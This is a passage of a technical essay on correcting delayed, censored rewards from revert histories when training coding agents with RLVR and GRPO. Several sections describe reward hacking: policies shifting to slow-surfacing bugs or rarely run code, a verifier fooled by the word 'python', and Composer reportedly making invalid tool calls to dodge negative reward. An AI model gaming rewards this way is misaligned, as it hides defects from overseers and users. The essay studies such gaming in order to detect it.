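The other option comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program called a *verifier* checks each answer, for example by running tests. Verifiers make mistakes, and researchers have worked out how to correct the reward for them. A project's revert history can be treated as a verifier that approves every change with no known failure. It wrongly approves a defective change with probability S(t), which is 0.792 at 14 days. Let "observed" be 1 for a clean change and 0 for a known defect. If nobody reverts sound changes, the debiased reward is

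r = (observed − S(t)) / (1 − S(t))

At 14 days, a clean change gets 1 and a known defect gets −0.792/0.208, or −3.8. The average is 0.958 − 0.042 × 3.8, which is again 0.80. Since 1 − S(t) equals F(t), the probability that a defect has surfaced by age t, the reward for a known defect can also be written as 1 − 1/F(t). Each known defect therefore lowers the total reward by 4.8 points compared with a clean change, 1 for itself and 3.8 for the defects still hidden, as in the positive-unlabeled loss.

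| Reward at 14 days | Clean change | Known defect | Average for sound changes | Average for defective changes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every survivor counts as correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.958 |
| Probability of being sound | 0.835 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Debiased | 1 | −3.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The probability has the correct overall average but barely distinguishes sound changes from defective ones. A sound change receives only 0.17 more than a defective one on average, slightly less than under the naive rule. The debiased reward restores the full difference of 1.

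The probability also depends on the assumed defect rate. If a new agent's true defect rate is 10% and the team still assumes 20%, the average reward is 0.82 instead of 0.90. The debiased reward averages 0.90 because it uses only the discovery curve. The probability works better when a model predicts the defect rate from each change's features, because a well-tested change then scores higher from the start. Most of the signal then comes from the model rather than from the change's own record.

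If teams sometimes revert sound changes, the verifier also has a false-negative rate, and the denominator becomes one minus the sum of the two error rates. Suppose a team reverts 1% of sound changes within 14 days for unrelated reasons. The rewards become 1.05 for a clean change and −4.0 for a reverted one. Ignoring these reverts would lower the average reward to 0.76, although they affect only eight of the 1,000 changes.

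### The price of an early reward

The debiased reward is correct on average at any age, but it is very noisy for young changes. If the defect rate is π, the reward's variance is π/F(t) − π², compared with π(1 − π) when the team knows every outcome.

| Age | Weight of a known defect, 1/F(t) | Reward for a known defect | Known defects per 1,000 changes | Changes needed to match 1,000 known outcomes |
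|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 289 | −288 | 0.7 | 360,000 |
| 3 days | 20.5 | −19.5 | 10 | 25,400 |
| 14 days | 4.8 | −3.8 | 42 | 5,800 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | −0.3 | 155 | 1,400 |
| 180 days | 1.05 | −0.05 | 190 | 1,070 |

Cursor's training cycle for Composer lasts about five hours. When changes are that old, most batches of 1,000 would contain one known defect or none, and a single defect would cancel the reward of 288 clean changes. An error in the discovery curve would also matter more, because nobody can measure F(t) precisely when it is only 0.3%.

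Capping the weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. A cap of 10 at three days would raise the average reward from 0.80 to 0.90. Waiting 14 days instead of three reduces the variance by about three quarters without adding bias.

### Weighting by length of follow-up

*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* is a third way to compute the reward, for a narrower outcome such as whether a change stays clean for 90 days. Let G(t) be the probability that a team has been able to follow a change for at least t days. Changes with enough follow-up get a weight of 1/G(t), so they also stand in for the ones that are too recent.

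Suppose half of an agent's 1,000 changes are 14 days old and half are 180 days old. Only the older half can have a 90-day record, so G(90) is 0.5. About 422 of those 500 stay clean for 90 days. Each gets a reward of 2, and every other change gets 0. The average is 0.845, the true share of changes that stay clean that long. Without the weights, the average would be 0.42, because the younger changes would count as failures.

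These weights also add noise. In this example, the variance is about seven times what it would be with full follow-up, and it would be 59 times that value if only a tenth of the changes were old enough. Weighting the failures instead of the successes reduces the noise, because there are fewer failures. The reward is then 1 minus the weight for a change that failed within 90 days, and 1 for every other change. A failure in the first 14 days has a weight of 1, since every change has that much follow-up, and a later one has a weight of 2. The average is still 0.845, but the variance is about a quarter of what it is when the successes are weighted.

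*Q-Learning with Censored Data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) brought censoring weights into reinforcement learning for medical treatment. *Q-learning* estimates the total future reward of each action. The paper's version starts from a patient's last treatment decision and works backward. The reward is survival time, which is unknown for patients who leave the study. The algorithm therefore weights each completed stage of treatment by the inverse of the probability that a patient would still be under observation at that point.

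They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-year cancer trial with a choice between aggressive and milder treatment at up to three stages. The learned policies achieved an average survival of a little over 17 months, compared with 17.85 for the best possible policy, and beat every fixed sequence of treatments even with 30% of patients censored. Deleting the censored patients made a moderate difference when dropout times were spread evenly, but caused substantial bias when few patients had long records. A team that is rapidly expanding its use of agents is in the second situation, because most of its changes are recent.

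Goldberg and Kosorok assume that censoring is unrelated to a patient's features. This fails for coding agents whenever newer versions have younger changes. *Constructing Stabilized Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Censored Data* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lets the weights depend on a patient's history and treatment, which for code could include the agent's version. But if all the newest version's changes are 14 days old, G(90) is zero for that version and the 90-day weights are undefined. The debiased reward can still score those changes if a discovery curve from older versions applies to them.

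Censoring weights are therefore better suited to learning from old logs. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) combines them with a second weight, the new policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old policy's probability. An action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. The paper's best estimator also uses a model that predicts outcomes. This estimator is unbiased if the censoring model is right and either the old policy's probabilities or the outcome model is right.

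They tested it on a simulation built from Starbucks app data, in which a policy picks one of ten offers to get customers to buy sooner. The correction reduced the squared error of the estimated policy values from 190 to 10.7. The average time to purchase under the learned policies improved much less, from 39.1 to 38.2. Using censoring weights without an outcome model gave 39.4, slightly worse than using an outcome model and ignoring censoring. Correcting a large bias in the estimates may therefore barely change the learned policy, perhaps because the bias affects most actions similarly.

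The ratio of probabilities is much harder to use for code than for ten offers. A change may contain thousands of tokens, and its ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If a new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the change gets a weight of about 21,000.

### Correcting the reward inside GRPO

Many RLVR systems use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

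GRPO cancels the effect of debiasing the reward when all the attempts are the same age. Suppose a team could deploy eight attempts at one task, and after 14 days one has a known defect. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the clean attempts have an advantage of 0.38 and the defective one has −2.65. Debiased rewards of 1 and −3.8 give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the difference between the rewards.

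*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. It shows that random errors multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which here equals F(t). At 14 days, the update from *Dr. GRPO*, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would be 21% as large as with known outcomes. In ordinary GRPO it would be 42% as large, because dividing by the smaller standard deviation of the raw rewards makes up for part of the reduction.

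In Dr. GRPO, the debiased reward restores the full signal on average. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the reward's standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues adjust the variance as well. In the 14-day example, the debiased reward has a variance of 0.92, of which 0.76 comes from chance differences in which defects have surfaced. Subtracting this leaves 0.16, the variance of the true outcomes, so GRPO divides by √0.16 = 0.4 instead of √0.92 ≈ 0.96.

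They first tested the method on school math problems with artificial errors. A small model reached 74.3% accuracy with correct rewards. When errors left 30% of the signal, it reached 62.2% without the correction and 68.3% with it. When errors left 10%, it reached 48.4% without the correction and 56.3% with it. Code that is 14 days old falls between these two cases.

They then used existing reward models and estimated their error rates from a labeled sample. The table shows accuracy with Dr. GRPO.

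| Task and reward model | Policy | Signal left | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Math, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Llama-3.2-1B | 46% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Math, AceMath-7B-RM | Qwen3-0.6B | 59% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Math, AceMath-7B-RM | Llama-3.2-1B | 59% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code, RM-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 24% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code, RM-Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 24% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

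The largest gains are 6.7 percentage points on math and 1.5 on code. The code results are the most relevant here because the task also involves code and because 24% is close to the 21% of signal left at 14 days.

Some of these gains may be due to chance. In one comparison with ordinary GRPO, correcting the reward without adjusting the variance lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory implies that the correction alone changes nothing in GRPO, so the 3.7-point drop suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. Four of the six gains in the table are smaller than this drop. El Mansouri and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that both steps are necessary.

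### Slower learning or a worse policy

A team could also leave the reward uncorrected and train for longer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) support this in *Rate or Fate?* with a mathematical model of GRPO. If errors are random and the verifier is better than chance, wrong solutions eventually disappear, and noise only delays this. A verifier based on revert histories is always better than chance, because F(t) is above zero at any age. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the number of updates needed late in training grows as 1/√F(t) in their model. Training on rewards computed at 14 days would then need about 2.2 times as many updates in that phase as training on known outcomes, and training on rewards computed at five hours would need 17 times as many.

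The model follows the average path of training, without sampling noise. A group in which every attempt gets the same reward provides no training signal for GRPO. With a 20% defect rate and groups of eight, 83% of groups would be informative if the team knew every outcome, compared with 29% at 14 days and 0.6% at five hours.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two small models by adding errors to the rewards and increasing the number of attempts per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. El Mansouri and colleagues also derive that noise lowers final accuracy when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, as it does in many systems.

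Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and attributed the disagreement to this penalty and to limited training budgets. They also report that false positives do more harm than false negatives. In one of Rad and colleagues' code experiments with 30% of the signal left, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. It scored 20.8 without errors. Hidden defects are false positives, so they are the more harmful kind of error.

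### Errors that the policy repeats

All these corrections assume that errors are random given the true outcome. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors are random matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a policy can learn to trigger systematic ones. In one controlled experiment they describe, the verifier approved any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

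*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied a subtler kind of systematic error, using 12,769 math problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers that the model itself had produced. When half the training data had such errors, a correction designed for noisy rewards did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even with the true error rates. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so training reinforced them.

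They found the same with real annotation errors in 600 database-query tasks, 372 of which needed fixing. Even with the correction, models trained on the original tasks scored 5.1 to 16.3 percentage points below models trained on the fixed tasks.

Gupta and Joshi list the 6.7 points on math as the largest gain from a correction with a real verifier. Another study they cover reported a gain of only 1.2 to 2.8 points. They found no test of these corrections against false positives the policy can learn to trigger, and no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks.

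Hidden defects in merged code are probably more like the errors that Zhu and Kang studied than like random errors, because the policy wrote them and reviewers missed them because they look right. Some kinds also surface much more slowly than others, as use-after-free errors did in the Firefox study. If delays are exponential with the averages from that study and a team applies the 60-day curve to every defect, a change with an input-validation error gets an average reward of −1.0 at 14 days and one with a use-after-free error gets 0.73, though both should get 0. The policy could therefore raise its reward by replacing bugs that surface quickly with bugs that surface slowly. A separate discovery curve for each kind of code reduces this error only where the team can recognize in advance which defects will surface slowly.

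Not every systematic error gets worse during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that accept some incorrect programs and found that training did not increase the share of these false positives. However, in one run, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand.

### One merged attempt per task

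GRPO needs a reward for several attempts at the same task, but a team usually merges only one. The other attempts have no revert history, and waiting doesn't help because nobody deploys them. Treating them as clean would give full reward to code that the team rejected.

A learned reward model can fill this gap by scoring every attempt, as the OpenHands critic does. The team trains it on merged changes with one of the corrected losses. New attempts have no follow-up yet, so the reward is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the predicted probability that the change is defective. If the model predicts defect probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% for four attempts, the mean reward is 0.80, and the advantages are +0.10, +0.05, 0 and −0.15 before any division by the standard deviation.

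With this approach, the large weights for young defects affect only the training of the reward model, which can average over thousands of changes. But the reward model learns mostly from code that passed review, so its scores for obviously broken attempts may be unreliable. Running the project's tests first would filter out many of these attempts.

The team can still use the merged attempt's own history later. Kubota and colleagues' estimator does this by adding a correction to the model's prediction, equal to the weighted outcome minus the predicted one. The same step works with the debiased reward. If the reward model gave the merged attempt a 90% chance of being sound, the correction at 14 days is +0.1 if the change is still clean and −4.7 if it has a known defect. The corrections average to zero if the prediction was right. If attempts like this one are defective 20% of the time, the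 average correction is −0.1, which lowers the average reward from 0.9 to the correct 0.8.

### Changes of different ages

When a team trains on outcomes from real projects, a batch will contain changes of many ages, and their raw rewards aren't comparable. For example, a batch could combine the two earlier cohorts of 1,000 changes, one 14 days old and the other 180 days old. If every unreverted change counts as correct, the younger changes have a mean advantage of +0.07 and the older ones −0.07, although both cohorts have the same defect rate.

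Debiasing each reward with F(t) at that change's age gives both groups an average reward of 0.80. The younger group still has about five times the variance of the older one, so its few known defects can dominate an update. A team can train on each age group separately or give noisier groups less weight.

The same problem arises when a team chooses between agents. In a *bandit problem*, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, such as ads, and learns from the results. When purchases arrive late, the algorithm can estimate an ad's purchase rate by dividing the purchases so far by the number expected by then if every click eventually led to one. For code, that means dividing known defects by the sum of F(t) over all changes. The 2,000 changes have about 232 known defects and a sum of 1,158, which gives the correct rate of 20%. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, compared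 with 1.65 for a simple average of the debiased rewards. Older changes account for most of the estimate, so the estimate is reliable only if the agent stayed the same throughout.

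## Checking the assumptions and the corrected reward

All the corrected rewards depend on F(t), the share of defects that have surfaced by age t, and a bad estimate of F(t) can do more harm than no correction. In the example of 1,000 merged changes, this happens at 14 days if a team assumes a mean discovery delay of 120 days when the true mean is 60.

### Code that nobody runs

Suppose an agent changes both busy code and quiet code, and 20% of the changes to each have defects. Defects in the busy code take 60 days on average to surface. Users run the quiet code a tenth as often, so its defects take 600 days on average. By day 90, the team has found defects in 15.5% of the busy-code changes but only 2.8% of the quiet-code changes.

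If every unreverted change counts as correct, busy changes earn an average reward of 0.845 and quiet ones 0.972. The policy can then raise its reward by making more of its changes in code that nobody looks at. Moving from 50% quiet changes to 80% would lift the average from 0.908 to 0.947 with the same number of defects. Applying the 60-day curve to both kinds of code gives busy changes the correct average of 0.80, but quiet ones still get 0.96, so the incentive remains.

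The check is to sort changes into bands by exposure, estimate a discovery curve for each band, and then redraw the curves with runs instead of days on the horizontal axis. In this example, the redrawn curves coincide. In both bands, 78% of defects surface within 9,000 runs, although the quiet code takes 900 days to reach that many. If the redrawn curves still differ, either the bands have different defect rates or one band's defects are harder to trigger.

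The team should also track what share of each checkpoint's changes falls in each band. A steady drift toward quiet code suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward, if the assigned tasks haven't changed.

### What failure-free use can prove

Even heavy use without a failure proves less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assume that it fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

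t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 180 days without a failure, the chance of another 180 is therefore only 50%. In the earlier calculation, a change with the same clean record had a 1.2% chance of being defective. That calculation assumed that 80% of changes are sound and that defects surface in 60 days on average. This one assumes neither, and it doesn't allow for a program with no faults. Most of the confidence in an old, clean change therefore comes from the assumed defect rate and delay curve.

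Some faults also take a very long time to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. With 10,000 copies running constantly, such a fault would surface about twice a year, but a team with a single server would probably never see it. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That is less than a fourfold improvement, and it took almost 12 times as much total testing.

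In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the test reliably recognizes a wrong result. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate.

The team can check the rewards for old, clean changes by recomputing them with a much longer delay curve that fits the observed months equally well. If the rewards change a lot, the data don't support them, and the team needs an audit to decide between the curves.

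### Misattributed fixes and silent rewrites

If a team traces a bug fix to the wrong change, it penalizes sound code. It can also miss a defect when a developer repairs it while rewriting the code and never mentions it, because the record shows only an ordinary edit. If developers repaired a quarter of all defects this way, the corrected defect rate would be about 15% instead of 20%, however long the team waited.

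Silent repairs are common in security work, as the Firefox study showed. Croft and colleagues also cite research in which over 65% of vulnerability patches were silent.

Hand-labeling can measure both errors if the team draws two random samples. For recorded failure events, reviewers check whether the event shows a defect in this change. For edits recorded as harmless, they check whether the edit repaired a defect. The second sample can reveal missed defects, though it is easy to neglect because most of those edits are harmless. Suppose 10% of the 42 failure events at day 14 are wrong, and 5% of 300 "harmless" edits to other changes repaired a defect. Then about 38 of the recorded failures are real and 15 defects were missed, so the true number of discovered defects is about 53.

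Two people should label each case separately, since the answer is often unclear. Croft and colleagues had two raters identify the vulnerable files, and the raters' agreement was substantial but not perfect (kappa = 0.701). They also couldn't reliably tell which earlier releases had the problem when a fix only added lines, such as a missing check, so they left those cases unknown. Reviewers of code changes also need an "unclear" option, because some histories can't be resolved.

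### Censoring that depends on quality

*Informative censoring* is censoring whose timing depends on the quality being measured, even after accounting for known features. For code, it happens when developers replace a change because they distrust it, or when users who hit a bug stop using the feature without reporting the bug.

Suppose that on day 14, developers replace 100 of the 958 changes that are still clean. If they choose at random, the Kaplan-Meier method correctly estimates that 15.5% of changes would have failed by day 90. If they choose changes they suspect are faulty, and all 100 do contain hidden defects, the estimate falls to 8.8%.

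The team can't tell from the data which of these happened. An agent with a defect rate of 10.7% could leave exactly the same record as the 20% agent with the well-aimed replacements. The records would match if 39% of the 10.7% agent's defects surfaced within 14 days, the rest followed with a mean delay of 60 days, and developers replaced its code at random.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. The paper considers animals exposed to several causes of death, where the data show only when each animal died and from which cause. For code, the two causes are failure and replacement. Some model with independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly, so a good fit "cannot be considered as any kind of confirmation" that the causes are independent. In one version of the paper's example, the true chance of surviving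 the first cause alone to age 10 is 37%, but an otherwise correct calculation that assumes independence gives 14%.

Features of the changes can help, but only with further assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such features overturn the result for two families of models, one of them proportional hazards. But hazards for code are often not proportional, as the earlier example of busy and quiet code showed.

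Without assumptions about censoring, the data still give bounds. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, state a result from 1976:

found by t ≤ would fail by t ≤ found or censored by t

The lower bound assumes that no censored change would have failed by time t, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would. The table gives both bounds for failure by day 90 in the 1,000-change example, where the true figure is 15.5%.

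| Follow-up | Kaplan-Meier estimate | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All changes followed for 90 days | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 100 replaced on day 14, at random | 15.5% | 14.4–24.4% |
| 100 replaced on day 14, all defective | 8.8% | 8.4–18.4% |
| Half the changes only 14 days old, half at least 90 | 15.5% | 9.8–57.8% |

The bounds always contain the true value, but their width equals the share of changes censored before day 90. Bounds on the eventual defect rate are nearly useless, since they run from 15.5% to 100% even with 90 days of follow-up on every change. Willems and colleagues describe such bounds as generally wide and uninformative, and narrow them by assuming a model of how features affect failure.

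A team can also estimate how strong the dependence would have to be to matter. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) notes that popular sensitivity models for hidden confounding don't apply directly to censored data, but a rough calculation is easy. In the third row of the table, 4.9% of the changes left in place fail between days 14 and 90. If the replaced changes were three times as likely to fail, the estimate would rise from 8.8% to 9.8%. They would have to be about 15 times as likely to fail for the estimate to reach the true 15.5%. Reading a few dozen of the replaced changes would show whether that is plausible.

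### Informative censoring also distorts the test

A team would normally test a reward model by comparing its predictions with later outcomes, but informative censoring can bias this comparison too. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) studied the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*. The usual estimate corrects for missing outcomes with inverse-probability-of-censoring weights, which assume independent censoring.

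In the simulations, collecting more data didn't remove the bias. In the worst case, the 95% confidence interval contained the true score in 64% of trials with 250 cases but in only 12% with 1,000, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

They therefore calculate the best and worst scores that the data allow. To compare two models, they use the fact that both predict the same outcome. Suppose model A gives a change a 90% chance of staying clean for 90 days and model B gives it 70%, but a refactoring replaces the change on day 14. If it would have stayed clean, A's squared error is smaller by 0.08. If it would have failed, B's is smaller by 0.32. The worst case for A assumes that every change like this one would have failed, so A's squared error on each is 0.32 larger than B's.

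Suppose A's average error on the other changes is 0.05 lower than B's. If 10% of changes are censored like this one, A's overall average error is still lower by at least 0.013. If 20% are censored, B's is lower in the worst case, so the data alone can't rank the two models. When Komiyama and Matsuda tried their test on three real datasets, the data supported the usual ranking only for mortgage prepayments, where little censoring occurred.

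### When the policy affects which outcomes are missing

Training can also change which outcomes are missing from the data. Cursor's Composer often calls tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command. Jackson and colleagues report that they originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. They fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

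The missing examples were no longer a random sample, which could bias the measured success rate. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate, so the true average is 60%. If the policy breaks its call on every hard task and the team discards those attempts, the measured success rate rises to 90% while the share of all tasks completed falls to 45%. Scoring the broken calls as failures gives the correct 45%.

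If the policy can influence whether an outcome is missing, the general rule is to score the missing outcome or model why it is missing. An outcome may be missing because a pull request never merges, a rewritten commit can't be traced, or the agent refactors its own change within days, which ends the observation. Nobody has reported a policy learning to exploit these gaps, but a team can watch for it by recording every attempt and plotting the share without a usable outcome, by reason and by checkpoint.

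Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe the same problem in lending, where a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Their correction fills in missing labels with calibrated predictions, and it needs some random checks of rejected applicants to validate the predictions for that group. The correction is only partial when the delay depends on the label. This happens with code because defects can be confirmed but soundness never is.

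A team could also keep giving a small random share of tasks to an old, frozen checkpoint. If defects start to surface faster for both the old and the new policy, the team's testing has probably improved. If defects surface faster only for the new policy, its code or behavior has changed.

### Backtesting from a past date

The most direct test of the correction is to apply it using only the data available a year ago. The team needs a *matured cohort* for this, meaning changes old enough that nearly all their defects should have surfaced.

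1. Choose a past date and hide everything learned after it, including later fixes, corrected labels and repository closures.
2. Fit the discovery curve and the reward model using only what remains.
3. For each change that was clean on that date, save the predicted probability of a failure event between then and today.
4. Compare the predictions with what happened.

If a change was clean at age a on the frozen date and is age b today, the prediction is

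p (S(a) − S(b)) / (1 − p + p S(a))

where p is its predicted defect probability. The backtest has to predict failure events because nobody can observe whether the remaining clean changes are sound.

Of 1,000 changes that were 14 days old a year ago, 958 were clean at that point, and the correct model predicts that 158 of those will have failed by now. Random variation could put the actual count between about 136 and 181, or in a wider range if defects cluster by project. A team that assumed a 30-day mean delay would have predicted only 70 failures.

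Information from after the frozen date can leak in. If the reward model is built on a language model trained after that date, the fixes may already be in the language model's training data. In slow projects, even a year isn't enough for the cohort to mature. Earlier work on dormant defects found that tests on immature labels rarely identify the best classifier.

The totals can also look right when the model is badly wrong, so the team should plot calibration by age. The table uses the earlier pair of 1,000-change cohorts and compares the predictions of two faulty models with the later failures. One model uses a single labeling propensity of 0.579 for all changes, and the other uses the correct 20% defect rate but assumes a 30-day mean delay.

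| Age on the frozen date | Still clean | Actual later failures | Predicted with one propensity | Predicted with a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 958 | 158 | 30 | 130 |
| 180 days | 810 | 10 | 138 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,768 | 168 | 168 | 130 |

The single propensity predicts the total exactly but is badly wrong for both age groups. The 30-day model looks tolerable for young changes, but it underestimates later failures among the old ones by a factor of 20, which is typical of a curve whose tail is too short. The team should make the same plot for each exposure band and policy version.

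Seeing no failures in a small group doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, a rare class made up about 8% of cases but arrived in bursts, and it was missing from 58% of 60-case windows. A formula that assumes independent arrivals predicts under 1%.

### Censoring old data on purpose

A second test uses old changes with known outcomes. The team hides part of each history so that the ages match those in its current data, runs the correction and compares the result with the full record. If it hides everything after day 14 for samples of 1,000 changes and uses the correct discovery curve, the estimated defect rates should center on 20%, with about 95% between 14% and 26%. A different center suggests an error in the code or the curve.

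The team should then repeat the test with informative censoring. For example, it could simulate developers silently rewriting half of the defective changes just before anyone found the defect. Only 21 defects would be on record at day 14, and the corrected estimate of the defect rate would be 10%. This shows how much such rewriting would distort the estimate, but not whether it happens in practice, because the team chose the censoring itself.

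### Auditing silent changes

Only an audit of a random sample of changes with no failure event gives direct evidence about them. Prati and de Faria show that the sample is representative if selection doesn't depend on the change or on the model's prediction. Auditing only the changes that look risky would overstate the defect rate unless the team weights the results by each change's chance of selection.

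To estimate a share s to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the team needs about

n = 1.96² s (1 − s) / m²

audits. At 14 days, 16.5% of clean changes in the example are defective, so a margin of five percentage points takes 212 audits and a margin of three takes about 590. Combined with the defects already found, the audited share gives the eventual defect rate.

Young changes are the best ones to audit. After 180 clean days only 1.2% are defective, so the team would need about 240 audits for a 95% chance of drawing at least one defective change. Very small audits provide little evidence even when every result is good. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected chance of success after n successes in a row, again for an observer with no prior opinion, which is 92% after ten sound changes.

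To estimate how many defects the auditors miss, the team can mix in changes whose defects were discovered later, without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors catch 21 of 30, they find about 70% of such defects. An observed share of 11.6% then implies a true share of 16.5%, but with only 30 planted cases, the uncertainty about the 70% alone gives a range of about 13% to 22%. The true share could be higher still, because the planted defects have all been found before and may be easier to catch than others.

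Audit findings should have their own event type, because mixing them with ordinary failure events would make discovery look faster than it is for changes nobody audited.

An audit is better for estimating a rate than for detecting a sudden change. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, tested methods that detect sudden changes using requested labels that arrive late. With few labels or long delays, these methods missed the change or detected it too late. In one experiment, a standard detector worked well only when more than a quarter of cases had labels. Detection based on the cases' features, which needs no labels, was faster. For code, that would mean monitoring the mix of files, languages and change sizes.

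### Comparing it with a fixed window

The corrected reward model also has to beat a second model of the same kind, trained without the correction. The team trains this second model only on changes that were at least 90 days old on the frozen date, labeled by whether they failed within 90 days. Both models score the changes merged over the next few months, whose outcomes have since matured. The team should try several waiting periods for the second model, because in Li and colleagues' advertising tests the best waiting period beat several corrections.

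Better predictions don't guarantee a better policy, so the final test is to train or select a policy with each reward and audit a random sample of each policy's changes. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 20% defect rate and a 15% one requires about 900 audited changes per policy. A team that can't audit that many can at least compare the policies on tasks with strong tests.

### When to drop the correction

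| Check | Result that counts against the correction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-window comparison | No better at predicting or ranking mature changes, with errors clustered by repository | Use the fixed window |
| Backtest | Predictions miss in the same direction on several frozen dates, even after the team refits the curve | Use the fixed window |
| Alternative delay curves | Curves that fit equally well rank the policies differently | Compare policies only at equal ages and exposure |
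| Informative censoring | A modest dependence, such as replaced changes failing twice as often, reverses the ranking | Audit replaced changes before choosing a policy |
| Random audit | The audited defect rate, adjusted for missed defects, rules out the model's estimate | Stop using the model's estimate and rely on the audit |
| Audits during training | The reward rises while the audited defect rate stays flat or gets worse | Stop training on this reward |

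The last result should stop training even if the reward model passes every other check, because the policy may be producing defects that the reward model can't detect. A team that drops the correction can use a fixed window, which at least compares all changes at the same age, rather than go back to scoring every surviving change as correct. If the team keeps its event record, it can try the correction again once more changes have matured.
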